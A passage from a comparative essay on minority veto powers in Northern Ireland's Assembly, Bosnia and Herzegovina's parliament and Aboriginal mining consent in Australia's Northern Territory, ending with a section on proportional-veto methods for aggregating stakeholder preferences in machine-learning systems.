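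The second concerned an amendment to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, with exceptions for murder, manslaughter and rape. The DUP was short of signatures, so its leader, Gavin Robinson, publicly appealed for "two other colleagues" to sign. He argued that after a week of street violence it would be reckless to remove the criminal justice response for young offenders. Matthew O'Toole, the SDLP's leader in the Assembly, objected that the amendment had nothing to do with either community's vital interests. The Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility after Northern Ireland incidents* reports both arguments.

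O'Toole's objection seems right. Robinson's concern was serious, but it was about public safety, which matters equally to unionists, nationalists and everybody else. On 30 June 2026, 32 nationalists and 16 Alliance members voted for the amendment and 34 unionists voted against it, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Chambré Weekly Bulletin* (2026). On those figures, the amendment failed with 58.5% support.

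The third petition stopped a bill that would have made the Department of Education plan for enough staff in schools that teach in Irish. In Republican News' *Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (2026), a strongly nationalist account, a pupil says one such school had grown from 13 pupils in 2015 to more than 350. Members debated the bill for nearly three hours but could not vote because the consideration period had not ended. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that the bill fell later in November.

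Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) reports the reasons unionists gave. Jon Burrows, who leads the smaller Ulster Unionist Party, said the bill duplicated work already under way and cost too much. Robinson linked the petition to a dispute about a Protestant parade at Drumcree, over which he accused Sinn Féin, the nationalist party behind the bill, of arrogance. A DUP colleague denied that the party was punishing anyone.

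Burrows's objections are ordinary reasons to vote against a bill. Robinson's are more worrying, because they suggest a party can use the veto on one subject to retaliate over another. In this case the veto also affected schools that serve a minority language, which are close to what Lijphart mainly wanted a mutual veto to protect.

### One large party or a loose rule

The simplest explanation for the heavy use of petitions before 2016 is that one party had enough seats to petition alone. A witness told a House of Commons committee that petitions lost most of their importance when the Assembly shrank from 108 seats to 90 and no party could reach the required 30 signatures alone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021). The requirement stayed at 30 signatures, so the share of members needed rose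 from 28% to 33%.

The fall in the number of petitions supports this explanation. Members filed an average of 23 a year from 2011 to 2016, but only about one a year is known since February 2024. The comparison is rough, because the earlier count includes many petitions against amendments to the same bill. The low numbers in the years between are weaker evidence, because the Assembly did not function from early 2017 to January 2020 or for most of 2022 and 2023.

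At the same committee hearing, Daniel Holder blamed the way the petition worked, saying that parties had essentially used it as a political veto when it should have led to measures being checked against human rights standards. The petitions of 2025 and 2026 support his view. No party had 30 seats, but unionists from different parties combined to use the petition on subjects as different as criminal justice and school staffing.

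The DUP's size explains much of how often members used the petition, and the lack of a test explains why they could use it on almost anything. Requiring more signatures makes a veto rarer, but when enough members agree, they can still block a measure for any reason.

### Reasons to keep the petition

The vote on observer status is the best case for the veto's defenders. Unionists no longer have a majority in the Assembly, and they were outvoted 50 to 33. Robinson argued that the motion would edge Northern Ireland away from its place in the United Kingdom. That place is the central question in politics for unionists, and nationalists wanted the same kind of protection when unionists were the majority. The motion's lack of legal force weakens the case, but it would be reasonable to allow a veto over a binding measure on the same subject.

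A test of vital interests would also need somebody to apply it, which could cause disputes that counting signatures avoids. Nationalists could describe observer status as a practical matter, for example, while unionists would call it constitutional, and each side might distrust an arbiter who agreed with the other.

agendaNi's *Support for Assembly reform widespread* describes a February 2026 paper which found that power-sharing was still the most popular system among unionists, nationalists and people who are neither. However, most people in all this research wanted changes, and support for power-sharing does not imply support for this veto.

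Agnew, who had used petitions himself, wanted to abolish designations and require a two-thirds majority instead, which would make every member's vote count equally. Under that rule, the measures on same-sex marriage, observer status and the age of criminal responsibility would still have failed, because none had more than about 60% support. A two-thirds rule lets any large enough minority block a measure, whether or not its members are unionists or nationalists, and like the petition, it doesn't limit which subjects can be blocked. It would also stop protecting unionists or nationalists if either group fell below a third of the votes and no other members voted with them.

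In November 2026, the Assembly's Committee on Procedures proposed the missing standing orders. An ad hoc committee could examine a petition during the 14 days, and new limits would stop members from using repeated petitions to delay a bill. Signers could choose to attach a statement to their petition. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* adds that the changes need cross-community approval, so either unionists or nationalists can block them.

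## Bosnia and Herzegovina: one veto reviewed by a court and one that is not

Unlike Northern Ireland's petition of concern, one of the vetoes in Bosnia and Herzegovina applies only when a decision threatens a people's "vital interest", and the Constitutional Court can rule on whether it does. Another veto covers every subject, and no court reviews its use. Both date from the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, which ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people. Both apply in the same parliament, so their effects are easier to compare than those of vetoes in two different countries.

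The constitution (ICL, *Bosnia and Herzegovina > Constitution*, 1995) recognizes three "constituent peoples": the mostly Muslim Bosniaks, the mostly Orthodox Christian Serbs, and the mostly Catholic Croats. It divides the country into two "entities": Republika Srpska, which is now largely Serb, and the Federation, which Bosniaks and Croats share. Both houses of parliament must approve every law. The House of Representatives has 42 members, two-thirds of them from the Federation, and the House of Peoples has five delegates from each people.

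### Entity voting

Entity voting lets the members from either entity stop a decision in either house.

1. A majority of those voting must support the measure.
2. If the majority includes at least a third of the votes from each entity, the measure passes.
3. If it does not, the chair and two deputy chairs, one from each people, have three days to reach an agreement.
4. If they fail, the house votes again. A simple majority is now enough, unless two-thirds or more of one entity's members vote against.

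| | House of Representatives | House of Peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Members from the Federation | 28 | 10 |
| Votes that block for the Federation | 19 | 7 |
| Members from Republika Srpska | 14 | 5 |
| Votes that block for Republika Srpska | 10 | 4 |

Ten members from Republika Srpska can therefore stop a law that the other 32 members of the lower house support, without giving a reason. The central parliament deals with fewer subjects than most parliaments, because the entities keep every power that the constitution does not assign to the central government. But the veto applies to everything within the parliament's powers, from customs to the budget.

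A broadcasting law passed in 2005 even though the Croat delegates in the House of Peoples voted against it (Babic, 2005, *Law on Public Radio Television System Adopted*). There are only five Croat delegates, and the Federation's veto needs seven votes. If four of the five Serb delegates had opposed the law instead, it would have failed.

### The vital interest procedure

The Croats had already tried the other veto against the same law and lost in court. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Decision on Admissibility and Merits* (2017) records each step of this procedure for a later bill that would have changed the election law.

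Federation voters elect one Bosniak and one Croat to the country's three-member Presidency. Each voter may vote for a candidate for either seat, so Bosniaks can help choose the Croat member. The bill would generally have required a winning Croat candidate to get more votes in heavily Croat areas than in heavily Bosniak ones, with the reverse for Bosniak candidates. It would also have redistributed seats in the Federation's own House of Peoples, leaving three cantons (regions) with no Bosniak delegate.

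1. On 4 May 2017, all five Bosniak delegates declared the bill destructive of their people's vital interest. Three would have been enough.
2. If neither of the other peoples' delegates had objected, the bill would have needed a majority among each people's delegates, and the Bosniaks could have defeated it. But all five Croats and three of the five Serbs rejected the claim.
3. A commission with one delegate from each people met the same day and could not agree.
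4. Four days later, the chairman of the House referred the dispute to the Court. The constitution asks the Court only to review "procedural regularity", but the Court interprets this as including whether the measure really is destructive.
5. On 6 July, the Court ruled that the bill did not violate the Bosniaks' vital interest and sent it back to parliament for an ordinary vote.

An ordinary vote still meant entity voting, so a bill that survives one veto can fail through the other.

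### What the Court counts as a vital interest

The constitution does not define a vital interest. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, objected that this left the Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina with a highly political task and no guidance. The Court describes this criticism and the test it has developed in a history of its own work.

The Court asks whether the measure affects a vital interest and whether it is destructive of that interest. It has refused to list the vital interests, but it treats each people's effective participation in political decisions as one, because this prevents any people from completely dominating another. It also holds that protecting vital interests must not endanger the functioning of the state.

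Two Croat claims about language and culture had opposite results. In 2004, the Court accepted a claim against a higher education bill because the bill did not guarantee equal use of the country's three official languages. Institutions would have been allowed to use only one or two of them. In 2005, the Court rejected a claim against the broadcasting law. The law affected a vital interest, but the Court found no grounds for concluding that it discriminated against Croats compared with the other two peoples.

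Blocking the education bill could have cost the country a World Bank loan. According to OHR's *The Council of Ministers Puts BiH's Future at Risk*, a statement by the international official who oversees the peace agreement, the loan included $12 million for education and $30 million for the budget if the law passed by 31 March 2004. The Court ruled in June, after that deadline, so its ruling was not the only obstacle to the loan.

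These two rulings suggest that the Court mainly asks whether a law treats the three peoples equally. Later rulings fit this reading. In 2013, for example, the Court rejected a claim against a residence law partly because no provision put any of the three peoples in a better or worse position. This test is much clearer than "vital interest", but it may miss laws that treat everyone alike on paper but hurt one group more. Young wanted a veto partly because of such laws.

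The test has limited what delegates can treat as a vital interest. They have claimed one in the dismissal of ministers, a commission on conflicts of interest and an electricity transmission company, but the Court rejected all three claims.

### How often each veto has stopped a measure

The best figures for entity voting come from *Mandatno izvješće o monitoringu rada Parlamentarne skupštine BiH* (2010), a report by CCI, a Bosnian civic organization that monitored every session from 1 November 2006 to 1 September 2010.

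| Year | Laws adopted | Laws rejected | Rejected for lack of entity votes | Share of all laws decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 40 | 20 | 9 | 15% |
| 2008 | 41 | 29 | 13 | 19% |
| 2009 | 62 | 46 | 38 | 35% |
| 2010, to 1 September | 27 | 35 | 23 | 37% |
| Total | 170 | 130 | 83 | 28% |

Most of the missing votes were from Republika Srpska. Of the 83 failures, 67 were in the lower house and 16 in the House of Peoples.

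Bahtić-Kunrath (2011), in *Of veto players and entity-voting*, studied adopted and rejected bills from the same parliamentary term. She concluded that entity voting discouraged compromise and let delegates from either entity "hijack" parliament for ethnic interests. Laws needed for closer ties with the European Union faced severe obstacles. Entity voting defeated most of the failed bills at their first reading, before parliament had worked through the details.

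The 83 failures probably understate the effect of the veto. The annual plans for the term listed 508 laws, and parliament adopted only 159 of them. Some of the rest may have appeared in more than one year's plan, but many never reached a deciding vote, and sponsors may have dropped some because they expected a veto.

Delegates have used the vital interest veto far less. Bahtić-Kunrath reports four uses in parliament's first 11 years and only one between 2006 and 2010. In that case, Bosniak delegates objected to a non-binding resolution calling for a law allowing a Croat public broadcaster. The Court held that it could not review the resolution because the resolution was not a "decision" in the constitutional sense.

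The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina lists 12 rulings on vital interests from 2004 to 2017. It accepted two claims, both in 2004. One was the claim about higher education, and the other was a Bosniak claim against changes to the law on refugees. The court rejected eight claims and found that the remaining two did not concern reviewable decisions. Its statistics show no further accepted claims up to the end of 2023.

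### Did the court make the difference?

The Court reduced the number of successful objections. In 10 of the 12 cases, the delegates of one people had tried to impose a voting rule that would let them defeat the measure, and the Court sent the measure back to an ordinary vote. If the delegates' declarations had been final, they could have blocked all 12 measures.

Review may also discourage delegates from objecting, but this is less certain. Bahtić-Kunrath thought the 2008 defeat had probably discouraged them, but Bosniak delegates brought seven more cases between 2012 and 2017 and lost them all. They may have wanted to delay the measures or show their voters that they had resisted, since even a failed claim can do both.

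Another, simpler explanation for the gap between the two vetoes is that Serbs had little reason to use the one the Court reviews. They made none of the 12 claims, while Bosniaks made ten and Croats two. Three Serb delegates can start a vital interest claim, but the Court may reject it, whereas four can block a measure through entity voting without involving the Court. Bosniaks and Croats had more reason to go to court because neither group alone has the seven votes needed for the Federation's veto in the House of Peoples.

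Entity voting also applies in both houses, while the vital interest procedure exists only in the House of Peoples. When a bill failed in the lower house, the delegates in the House of Peoples had nothing to object to.

The Croat delegates' record partly tests these explanations. They could not use entity voting on their own, yet they took only two cases to court, the last in 2005. The Court's strictness may have discouraged them, but they had other ways to resist. They could seek allies among the Serbs, or they could stay away. The House of Peoples cannot meet without at least three delegates from each people, so three absent Croats can stop all its business without review.

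Politics also affected how often members used entity voting. The share of laws it blocked more than doubled between 2007 and 2010, although the rule did not change. The previous parliament had adopted 229 laws, 59 more than its successor. After 2006, the governing coalition included a Serb party whose leader, Milorad Dodik, spoke of independence for Republika Srpska, and a Bosniak party that wanted to abolish the entity.

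Even hostile parties compromised when a deadlock would hurt them. On 16 December 2009, the lower house rejected the budget for 2010. After urgent talks, both houses adopted a new version on 30 December. CCI suspected that the politicians wanted to protect their own positions in an election year.

The comparison suggests that limiting one veto to a defined category and having a court review it prevented many weak objections from succeeding. But this did little for parliament as a whole, because another veto without these limits was still available.

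### Jews, Roma and others without a veto

The constitution mentions "Others" alongside the three peoples but gives them no seats in the House of Peoples. They include Jews, Roma and people who identify with none of the three. With no census since 1991 to draw on, Bahtić-Kunrath estimated that minorities and the children of mixed marriages made up about 7% of the population. Others can win seats in the lower house, where they count towards their entity's veto, but they cannot make a vital interest claim of their own.

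They also cannot become members of the Presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion from both bodies. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this exclusion was discriminatory.

The same court later ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who identifies simply as a citizen of the country, and Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak who lives in Republika Srpska. Pilav belongs to a constituent people but could not stand for the Presidency there, because only a Serb can represent that entity. The system thus protects the three peoples as groups but prevents some of their members from standing for the Presidency where they live.

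In 2017, the Bosniak delegates cited *Sejdić and Finci* in their claim against the election bill. They argued that the bill would preserve and worsen the discrimination found in that case, and that the consequences for the country would harm Bosniaks too. Jews and Roma had a more direct complaint, but they had no delegates who could raise it.

One remedy would be to give the Others a veto as well. Kulenović, in *Uloga sudova/vijeća u određenju sadržaja pojma vitalnog interesa naroda*, sees no conceptual obstacle to extending the list of vital interests to them, but expects courts to have difficulty judging violations. The Others are not a single people, and a Roma family and a Jewish congregation may need protection from different things. Opening public offices to everyone and enforcing individual rights would avoid the need for one spokesman for them all. The constitution already gives the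 European Convention on Human Rights priority over other law.

Slaven Kovačević challenged the system as a voter instead of a candidate, complaining that ethnic and territorial rules prevented him from voting for the candidates he preferred. As ConstitutionNet's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* reports, the European Court ruled in August 2023 that these restrictions violated human rights. In June 2025, however, its Grand Chamber declared his application inadmissible, so the earlier ruling did not stand. *Sejdić and Finci* remained binding, but more than 15 years after that judgment, the country had not changed its constitution to comply.

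In 2006, before the judgment, a package of amendments fell two votes short of the required two-thirds majority. It would have enlarged the lower house, reserved at least three seats there for Others, and confined the House of Peoples to vital interest questions. According to Forum of Federations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2006), its opponents objected mainly because it kept entity voting. The package would probably have left most of the blocking in place, since about four-fifths of the blocking over the next four years happened in the lower house. But its defeat left both vetoes unchanged and the Others without reserved seats. Either entity can also block any new amendment in parliament.

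### The vetoes as a condition of peace

The strongest reason for accepting these drawbacks is that there might have been no common state without the vetoes. World Politics Review's *Bosnia's Elections Won't Solve Institutional Gridlock* notes that the Dayton agreement both ended the war and safeguarded the political position of the Serb and Croat minorities. Serb leaders had fought against living in a state where others could outvote them, and they controlled territory and an army. Macé and Treibich's argument about voluntary cooperation fits well here, because a party that can leave may join only if it has a veto.

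The country has not returned to war since 1995, but the vetoes may not be the reason. Foreign troops stayed after the agreement, and an international High Representative can impose laws when parliament fails to act, as happened with eight laws in September 2009. This power also lowers the risk of using a veto, since the High Representative may eventually impose an urgent law that was blocked.

Peace may not have required such a broad veto either. ECFR's *Hostage state* points out that the constitution already gives the three groups extensive autonomy. Republika Srpska runs most of its own affairs, and losing a vote on customs policy would not change that. Its politicians could reply that autonomy is safe only if they can stop parliament from taking powers from the entities. This is a good reason to let them veto transfers of power, but not every law.

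A narrower veto would still need a judge whom each side accepted. The Constitutional Court seems well designed for this role. Four of its nine judges come from the Federation and two from Republika Srpska. The president of the European Court of Human Rights selects the other three, who cannot be citizens of Bosnia and Herzegovina or a neighbouring country. But in 2024 the court had only seven judges, because Republika Srpska's assembly had not filled the entity's two seats.

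Croat leaders have also rejected the Court's judgment. Hina, the Croatian news agency, reported that after the Court ruled against them on the broadcasting bill, some called for a third entity to protect Croat interests. Under the present rules, a Croat entity would have given them a veto that the Court could not review.

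## Aboriginal consent to mining in Australia's Northern Territory: a veto over one category

Aboriginal landowners in Australia's Northern Territory can refuse to let companies explore for minerals on their land. The veto covers only this kind of decision, and a map and a licence application are usually enough to show whether it applies. The owners do not have to give a reason, and, unlike in Bosnia and Herzegovina, no court has to decide whether a vital interest is at stake.

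The veto comes from the Parliament of Australia's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976* (2019), described here mainly as it stood in April 2019. According to the Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production*, the Act followed a commission of inquiry by the judge Edward Woodward, who thought that land rights needed to include a right to prevent mining. Trusts hold the land for its traditional owners and cannot sell it. Aboriginal land now makes up about half of the Territory. The Territory government owns the minerals under it, apart from uranium, so the traditional owners control access to the land but not the minerals. This arrangement is close to the veto over reservation land that Young wanted for American Indians.

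### Who the owners are and how they consent

The Act defines traditional owners as a local descent group whose members share spiritual ties to a site that give them primary responsibility for the site and the land. Aboriginal tradition must also entitle them to forage there. Other Aboriginal people may live on the land without being its traditional owners.

Four land councils negotiate on the owners' behalf. An application goes through these steps:

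1. The Territory's mining minister allows a company to open talks with the land council.
2. The company submits a proposal, normally within three months. It must describe the exploration work, its likely effects, and how the company would extract any minerals it found.
3. The council meets the owners. The company may present its plans at the first meetings, but the owners can exclude it from later ones.
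4. The council may consent only if the owners understand the terms and accept them as a group, and if the terms are reasonable. It must also consult other Aboriginal communities that the work may affect, but they have no veto.
5. The federal minister then has 30 days to consent or refuse. If the minister does not respond, the Act treats this as consent.

To accept the terms "as a group", the owners must follow the process their tradition prescribes for such decisions or, if there is none, a procedure they agree on themselves. This is not necessarily a majority vote.

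### Refusals, silence and the national interest

A refusal blocks new applications for the same land for five years. The original company then has 30 days to apply again, and if it does not, others may apply. The land council can ask the federal minister to reopen the matter sooner. Before agreeing, the minister must be satisfied that the owners did not refuse in order to get more money, that their original concern no longer applies, and that the public interest requires a new application. A refusal of mineral exploration does not block an application to explore for oil or gas, and vice versa.

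The Parliament of Australia has changed what happens when the council makes no decision on an application. Under the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment Act (No. 3) 1987*, the council normally had 12 months for talks, and failing to decide by then counted as consent. By 2019, the standard period was 22 months, counted from the January after the council received the application, and the application lapsed if the council had not decided by the end. The later rule better protects owners who need more time or cannot agree among themselves.

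The federal government can override a refusal by having the Governor-General proclaim that the national interest requires the licence. Either house of Parliament can cancel the proclamation within 15 sitting days, which is a real check because governments often lack a Senate majority. If the proclamation stands, the company and the council have 180 days to agree on terms, after which either can ask for an arbitrator. The owners can still influence the conditions but can no longer stop the work.

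The veto also has gaps. On part of Groote Eylandt, an island off the Territory's coast, an arbitrator can impose terms for exploration even if the owners object. If a mining right existed before the land became theirs, and its holder already had a right to renew it, the owners cannot refuse the renewal. They have no veto over a mine on someone else's land that pollutes a river running through their own. The village in the water example would likewise have no veto if the authority released the water upstream.

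### The single chance to refuse since 1987

The original Act let owners refuse consent at both the exploration and mining stages. According to an account published by the Parliament of Australia, Aboriginal owners and mining companies reached only one agreement under the Act in its first ten years. The industry and the Territory government complained about delays and the risk that owners could refuse permission to mine after a company had paid for exploration.

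The 1987 amendment removed the second refusal. If exploration succeeds, the company and the land council have 12 months to negotiate terms for a mine. After that, either can ask for a mining commissioner, who first tries conciliation and then sets terms that the two sides should have reached in "commercial arms' length negotiations". If the company accepts those terms and the council refuses to sign, the minister signs for the council.

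The owners therefore have to decide about a mine before anyone knows whether there are any minerals there. They have some protection if the plans change. The minister can cancel an exploration licence if the work departs from the original proposal and harms the land and the people so badly that the council would not have consented. A similar rule applies to a mine that differs from the one the company first described. In both cases, the minister must also find that the national interest does not require the work to continue.

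### What a power to refuse is worth

A veto can change the terms of a project as well as stop it. Suppose a mine would earn a company 100 million dollars after its own costs and cause the owners a loss of 20 million. The total gain is 80 million. If the owners can refuse, they will accept nothing below 20 million, and the company will pay nothing above 100 million. A common way to model such bargaining pays the veto holder its loss plus a share of the gain:

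payment = *L* + *s*(*G* − *L*)

Here *L* is the owners' loss, *G* is what the mine is worth to the company, and *s* is the owners' share of the gain. If the two sides bargain equally well, *s* is one half.

| Owners' rights | Payment | Owners' net result | Company's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −20 | 100 |
| Compensation only | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Veto | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If the mine would destroy a sacred site and the owners would need 120 million to accept that loss, no deal is possible and they refuse. The same veto improves the terms of one project and stops the other, without any official having to price the site. For some sites, the owners might refuse any amount.

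The even split depends on how long each side can wait. Owners who urgently need money may settle for little more than their loss, while a company with other places to explore can walk away. Bargaining can also fail even when a deal is possible, for example if each side hides what terms it would accept.

The example also helps explain the complaint about two vetoes. Suppose exploration costs 5 million, does no harm itself, and has a 10% chance of finding the deposit worth 100 million. If the owners can refuse after the discovery, the company cannot recover the 5 million by walking away. It would pay 60 million for consent and keep 40 million, so its expected return from exploring is 4 million, which is less than the cost of exploring.

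| | Owners can refuse after a discovery | Terms agreed before exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if the mine opens | 60 | 35 |
| Company's expected profit from exploring | −1 | 1.5 |
| Does the company explore? | No | Yes |
| Owners' expected gain | 0 | 1.5 |

If the two sides fix a payment of 35 million in advance, both expect to gain. Giving up the second veto can therefore benefit the owners too, as long as they can bargain properly over the first.

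This argument is weaker when the owners don't know where a mine might go. Suppose mining would cause them a loss they value at 20 million at half of the possible deposits and 200 million at the other half. The average loss is 110 million, more than any mine is worth, so if they have only one veto, they should refuse all exploration. A second veto would let them allow exploration and then refuse only the mines that would cause the larger loss. Removing it can therefore lead owners to refuse exploration more often.

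### Limits on selling consent

The Act is meant to stop owners from charging for permission to explore. An exploration agreement must compensate them for damage and disturbance, but it may not include payment for the minerals or for the consent itself. The 1987 amendment also made payments outside authorized agreements a crime, with up to two years in prison for an individual.

The owners thus have a full veto at the stage where the law allows them only compensation. At the mining stage, they can negotiate for much more but can no longer refuse. How much they get may depend on whether the commissioner imagines a commercial negotiation in which the landowner is free to refuse. In the first example, such a landowner could ask for about 60 million, while one who had to let the mine proceed might get little more than 20 million.

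In practice, the two stages are harder to separate. The owners know that allowing exploration may lead to a mine, so companies and land councils discuss possible mining before any drilling begins. The Northern Territory Government complains in its *Submission to the Inquiry* (2013) that companies must describe mines before they have found a deposit. The owners need this information, however, because they will not get another chance to refuse.

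### Grants, refusals and delays

The most detailed figures come from the Northern Territory Government, which receives mining royalties and wanted faster approvals. They mostly cover the five years after amendments took effect in 2007.

| | Aboriginal land | Other land |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration licences granted since 2007 | 133 | More than 1,400 |
| Applications received, 2011–12 | 88 | 336 |
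| Average time to grant a licence | 54 months | 9 months |
| Share of land under exploration licence | 9% | 61% |

Land councils refused 123 licences over the same five years, almost as many as the government granted. That count excludes areas that owners withheld from licences they otherwise accepted. One application became 20, with consent for one area and refusal for the other 19. Withheld areas are sometimes very small and often contain waterholes or sacred sites.

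These partial refusals are some of the best evidence that the veto can improve a project. They also ease the problem of having to decide before exploration, because the owners can exclude places they already know they want to protect. The Northern Territory Government objected to the paperwork and proposed handling these areas in the exploration agreement instead. That would be simpler, but the owners would have a contract term instead of a refusal protected for five years.

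The approval process delayed many projects whether or not the owners objected. It took an average of 43 months from permission to negotiate to federal approval. Even a refusal took 32 months, although it required no agreement on terms. The Territory government estimated that talks over one large petroleum permit in the Daly River area would cost $260,000, and exploration there did not go ahead. The government granted only one petroleum permit on Aboriginal land in six years.

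The Territory government blamed the Act's procedures for much of this. It pointed out that companies reached far more agreements on land covered by the Native Title Act, often with the same land councils. But native title holders have no comparable veto, so companies there can proceed after a refusal. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of slow procedures from that of the veto.

In their *Joint feedback on the Mineral Development Taskforce* (2023), the Central Land Council and Northern Land Council blame the Territory government for some of the delay. They say that when talks expire without an extension, the government automatically lets a new application for the land proceed, which encourages companies to hold their place in the queue without negotiating seriously.

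### Did the veto stop projects or improve them?

It did both, and the balance appears to have changed. In the first decade, when there were two chances to refuse and only one agreement was reached, the law mainly stopped or postponed projects. After 2007, slightly more than half of the recorded decisions led to a licence. The 1987 change probably contributed, but the amount of Aboriginal land, mineral prices and the councils' experience also changed.

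Large projects that have gone ahead include gold mining in the Tanami Desert, where one operation produces about 500,000 ounces a year, and the Mereenie and Palm Valley oil and gas fields, according to the Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements*. The council calls the Act the most effective land rights law in Australia for both Aboriginal people and developers. The council has a reason to praise the Act because it administers it, but these projects at least show that the veto does not shut out the industry.

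There is less evidence about the terms of agreements. The Northern Territory Government reports annual rents of $10,000 to $20,000 per licence and payments of 5–7% of a company's spending on the ground. Without similar figures for land where owners cannot refuse, nobody can tell how much of this money owners receive because of the veto.

The same submission estimates that opening half of the available Aboriginal land to exploration would bring in about $26 million in rent over ten years. That is about $33 a year for each of the roughly 79,000 Aboriginal people in the four councils' areas. Owners who refuse mainly give up the chance of a mine, with its royalties and jobs. That loss could be large, but most exploration never leads to a mine.

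### Repeated requests and control of the money

The Act protects owners from some kinds of pressure, since they can exclude company representatives from meetings and outsiders may not pay them privately. But a refusal lasts only five years, while consent can lead to a mine that operates for decades. If each new request takes another 32 months to decide, a company can ask about five times in 40 years. If the owners have a 20% chance of consenting each time, independently of earlier decisions, the chance that they consent at least once is 67%. Some consents may reflect a real change of mind, perhaps by a new generation, but others may come from exhaustion.

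Control of mining money is another source of conflict. Governments pay amounts equal to the royalties from mining on Aboriginal land into a public account, which helps to fund the land councils. The councils therefore advise owners on mining while depending partly on the money it produces. Until 2006, they were entitled to 40% of these payments. Parliament then let the minister set their budgets, and the councils objected to the loss of independence.

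The next change was the *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment (Economic Empowerment) Bill 2021*. According to a briefing by Australia's parliamentary library, the account had grown to $1.3 billion, and the bill moved about half to a new investment corporation. The land councils choose most of the corporation's board, with two members each, so the two smallest councils, which cover about 4,200 people, have as many seats as the two largest, which cover about 75,000. The scholar Jon Altman also objected that Aboriginal people who are not traditional owners had no representation on the board.

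The Parliament of Australia's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment (Economic Empowerment) Act 2021* changed the mining rules too. According to the library's briefing on the bill, the changes covered geothermal energy, clarified the rules for meetings with owners, and removed the need for federal approval of some projects. The Minerals Council of Australia supported the changes in its *MCA Submission on Aboriginal Land Rights (NT) Amendment Bill 2021* and stated that they would not affect owners' control over proposals.

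### Free, prior and informed consent

In their 2023 feedback, the Central Land Council and Northern Land Council asked companies to give owners enough information to make decisions based on "free, prior and informed consent". This is the standard in the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. *Free* means without coercion, *prior* means before the decision, and *informed* means with a proper understanding of the project. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the declaration but later endorsed it.

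Article 32, which covers mining, requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands or resources. Many governments take this as a duty to seek agreement. When the United States endorsed the declaration in 2010, it said the standard called for meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement.

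Other articles give this reading some support. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 requires states to take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores hazardous materials on Indigenous lands without consent. The drafters did not word Article 32 this way.

Those who think Indigenous peoples can refuse reply that consent means little if a state may proceed without it. The UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples took this view in a 2018 study, treating the power to withhold consent as part of the standard. Article 26 also recognizes a right to control traditional lands. However, Article 46 allows lawful and strictly necessary limits on the declaration's rights, so even on this reading a refusal need not be final.

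The Northern Territory's law gives Aboriginal landowners more power than a duty to consult would, but less than an absolute veto. Their refusal stands unless the government openly invokes the national interest and neither house of Parliament objects. The owners have this power even though Parliament passed the Act 31 years before the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

Canada has gone further in writing the declaration into its law, but its courts have been reluctant to call consent a veto. In *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), a case about a radioactive waste site at Chalk River, Ontario, the Federal Court held that the nuclear regulator should have taken the declaration into account when it assessed whether consultation had been adequate. The court said the consent standard required a robust process aimed at reaching agreement but did not amount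 to a veto, and it sent the parties back to consult. It rejected a veto even though the declaration's wording is stronger for hazardous waste than for mining.

Canada's Parliament passed the Building Canada Act a few months later. The law lets the cabinet speed up projects it considers to be in the national interest. The government must consult affected Indigenous peoples first, but it does not need their consent. In the Northern Territory, a national-interest declaration overrides the owners' power to refuse, whereas the Canadian law gives Indigenous peoples no such power in the first place.

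In December 2025, most of the judges in *Gitxaała v. British Columbia* at the province's Court of Appeal found that letting people register mineral claims online before First Nations had been consulted was inconsistent with Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. They also found that the province's 2019 law on the declaration had immediate legal effect. Premier David Eby responded that his government would amend that law. The ruling concerned the failure to consult before granting claims, so it did not give First Nations the power to refuse them. Traditional owners in the Northern Territory can already refuse at the corresponding stage, before a company receives its exploration licence.

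## Stakeholder vetoes in machine-learning systems

Landowners in the Northern Territory decide for themselves whether to refuse a mine, but a machine-learning system often has to estimate what each person would refuse, either from their past behaviour or by simulating them. Such a system may also have endless possible actions, so nobody can list them all and strike some off.

### A share of all possible behaviour

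Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider an AI system that acts for several people with different goals. They model its environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in them, and the probabilities of what happens next. A policy specifies how often the system takes each action in each situation. Each person has a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and they prefer policies with a higher expected score.

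The obvious method, adding up everyone's rewards, gives a total that depends on the scale used for each person. Doubling one person's rewards doubles their weight in the total without changing which policy is best for them. A system that learns people's rewards from their behaviour can't detect the difference, because both scales lead to the same behaviour. Alamdari and colleagues therefore consider rules that use only people's rankings, including the proportional veto core.

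The core lets a group block a share of the options in proportion to its size, so the system must measure shares of an infinite set. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. The share of the options in any part of the shape is that part's share of the volume, which is also the chance that a random point in the shape falls there.

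With *n* people, the procedure works as follows:

1. The first person cuts off the part of the shape they like least, with a volume just under 1/*n* of the whole. A computer finds where to cut by trial, narrowing the range each time.
2. Each of the others in turn cuts off the same volume from what is left.
3. The *n* cuts remove slightly less than the whole shape, so a small piece remains. The system adopts the policy in that piece with the highest total reward.

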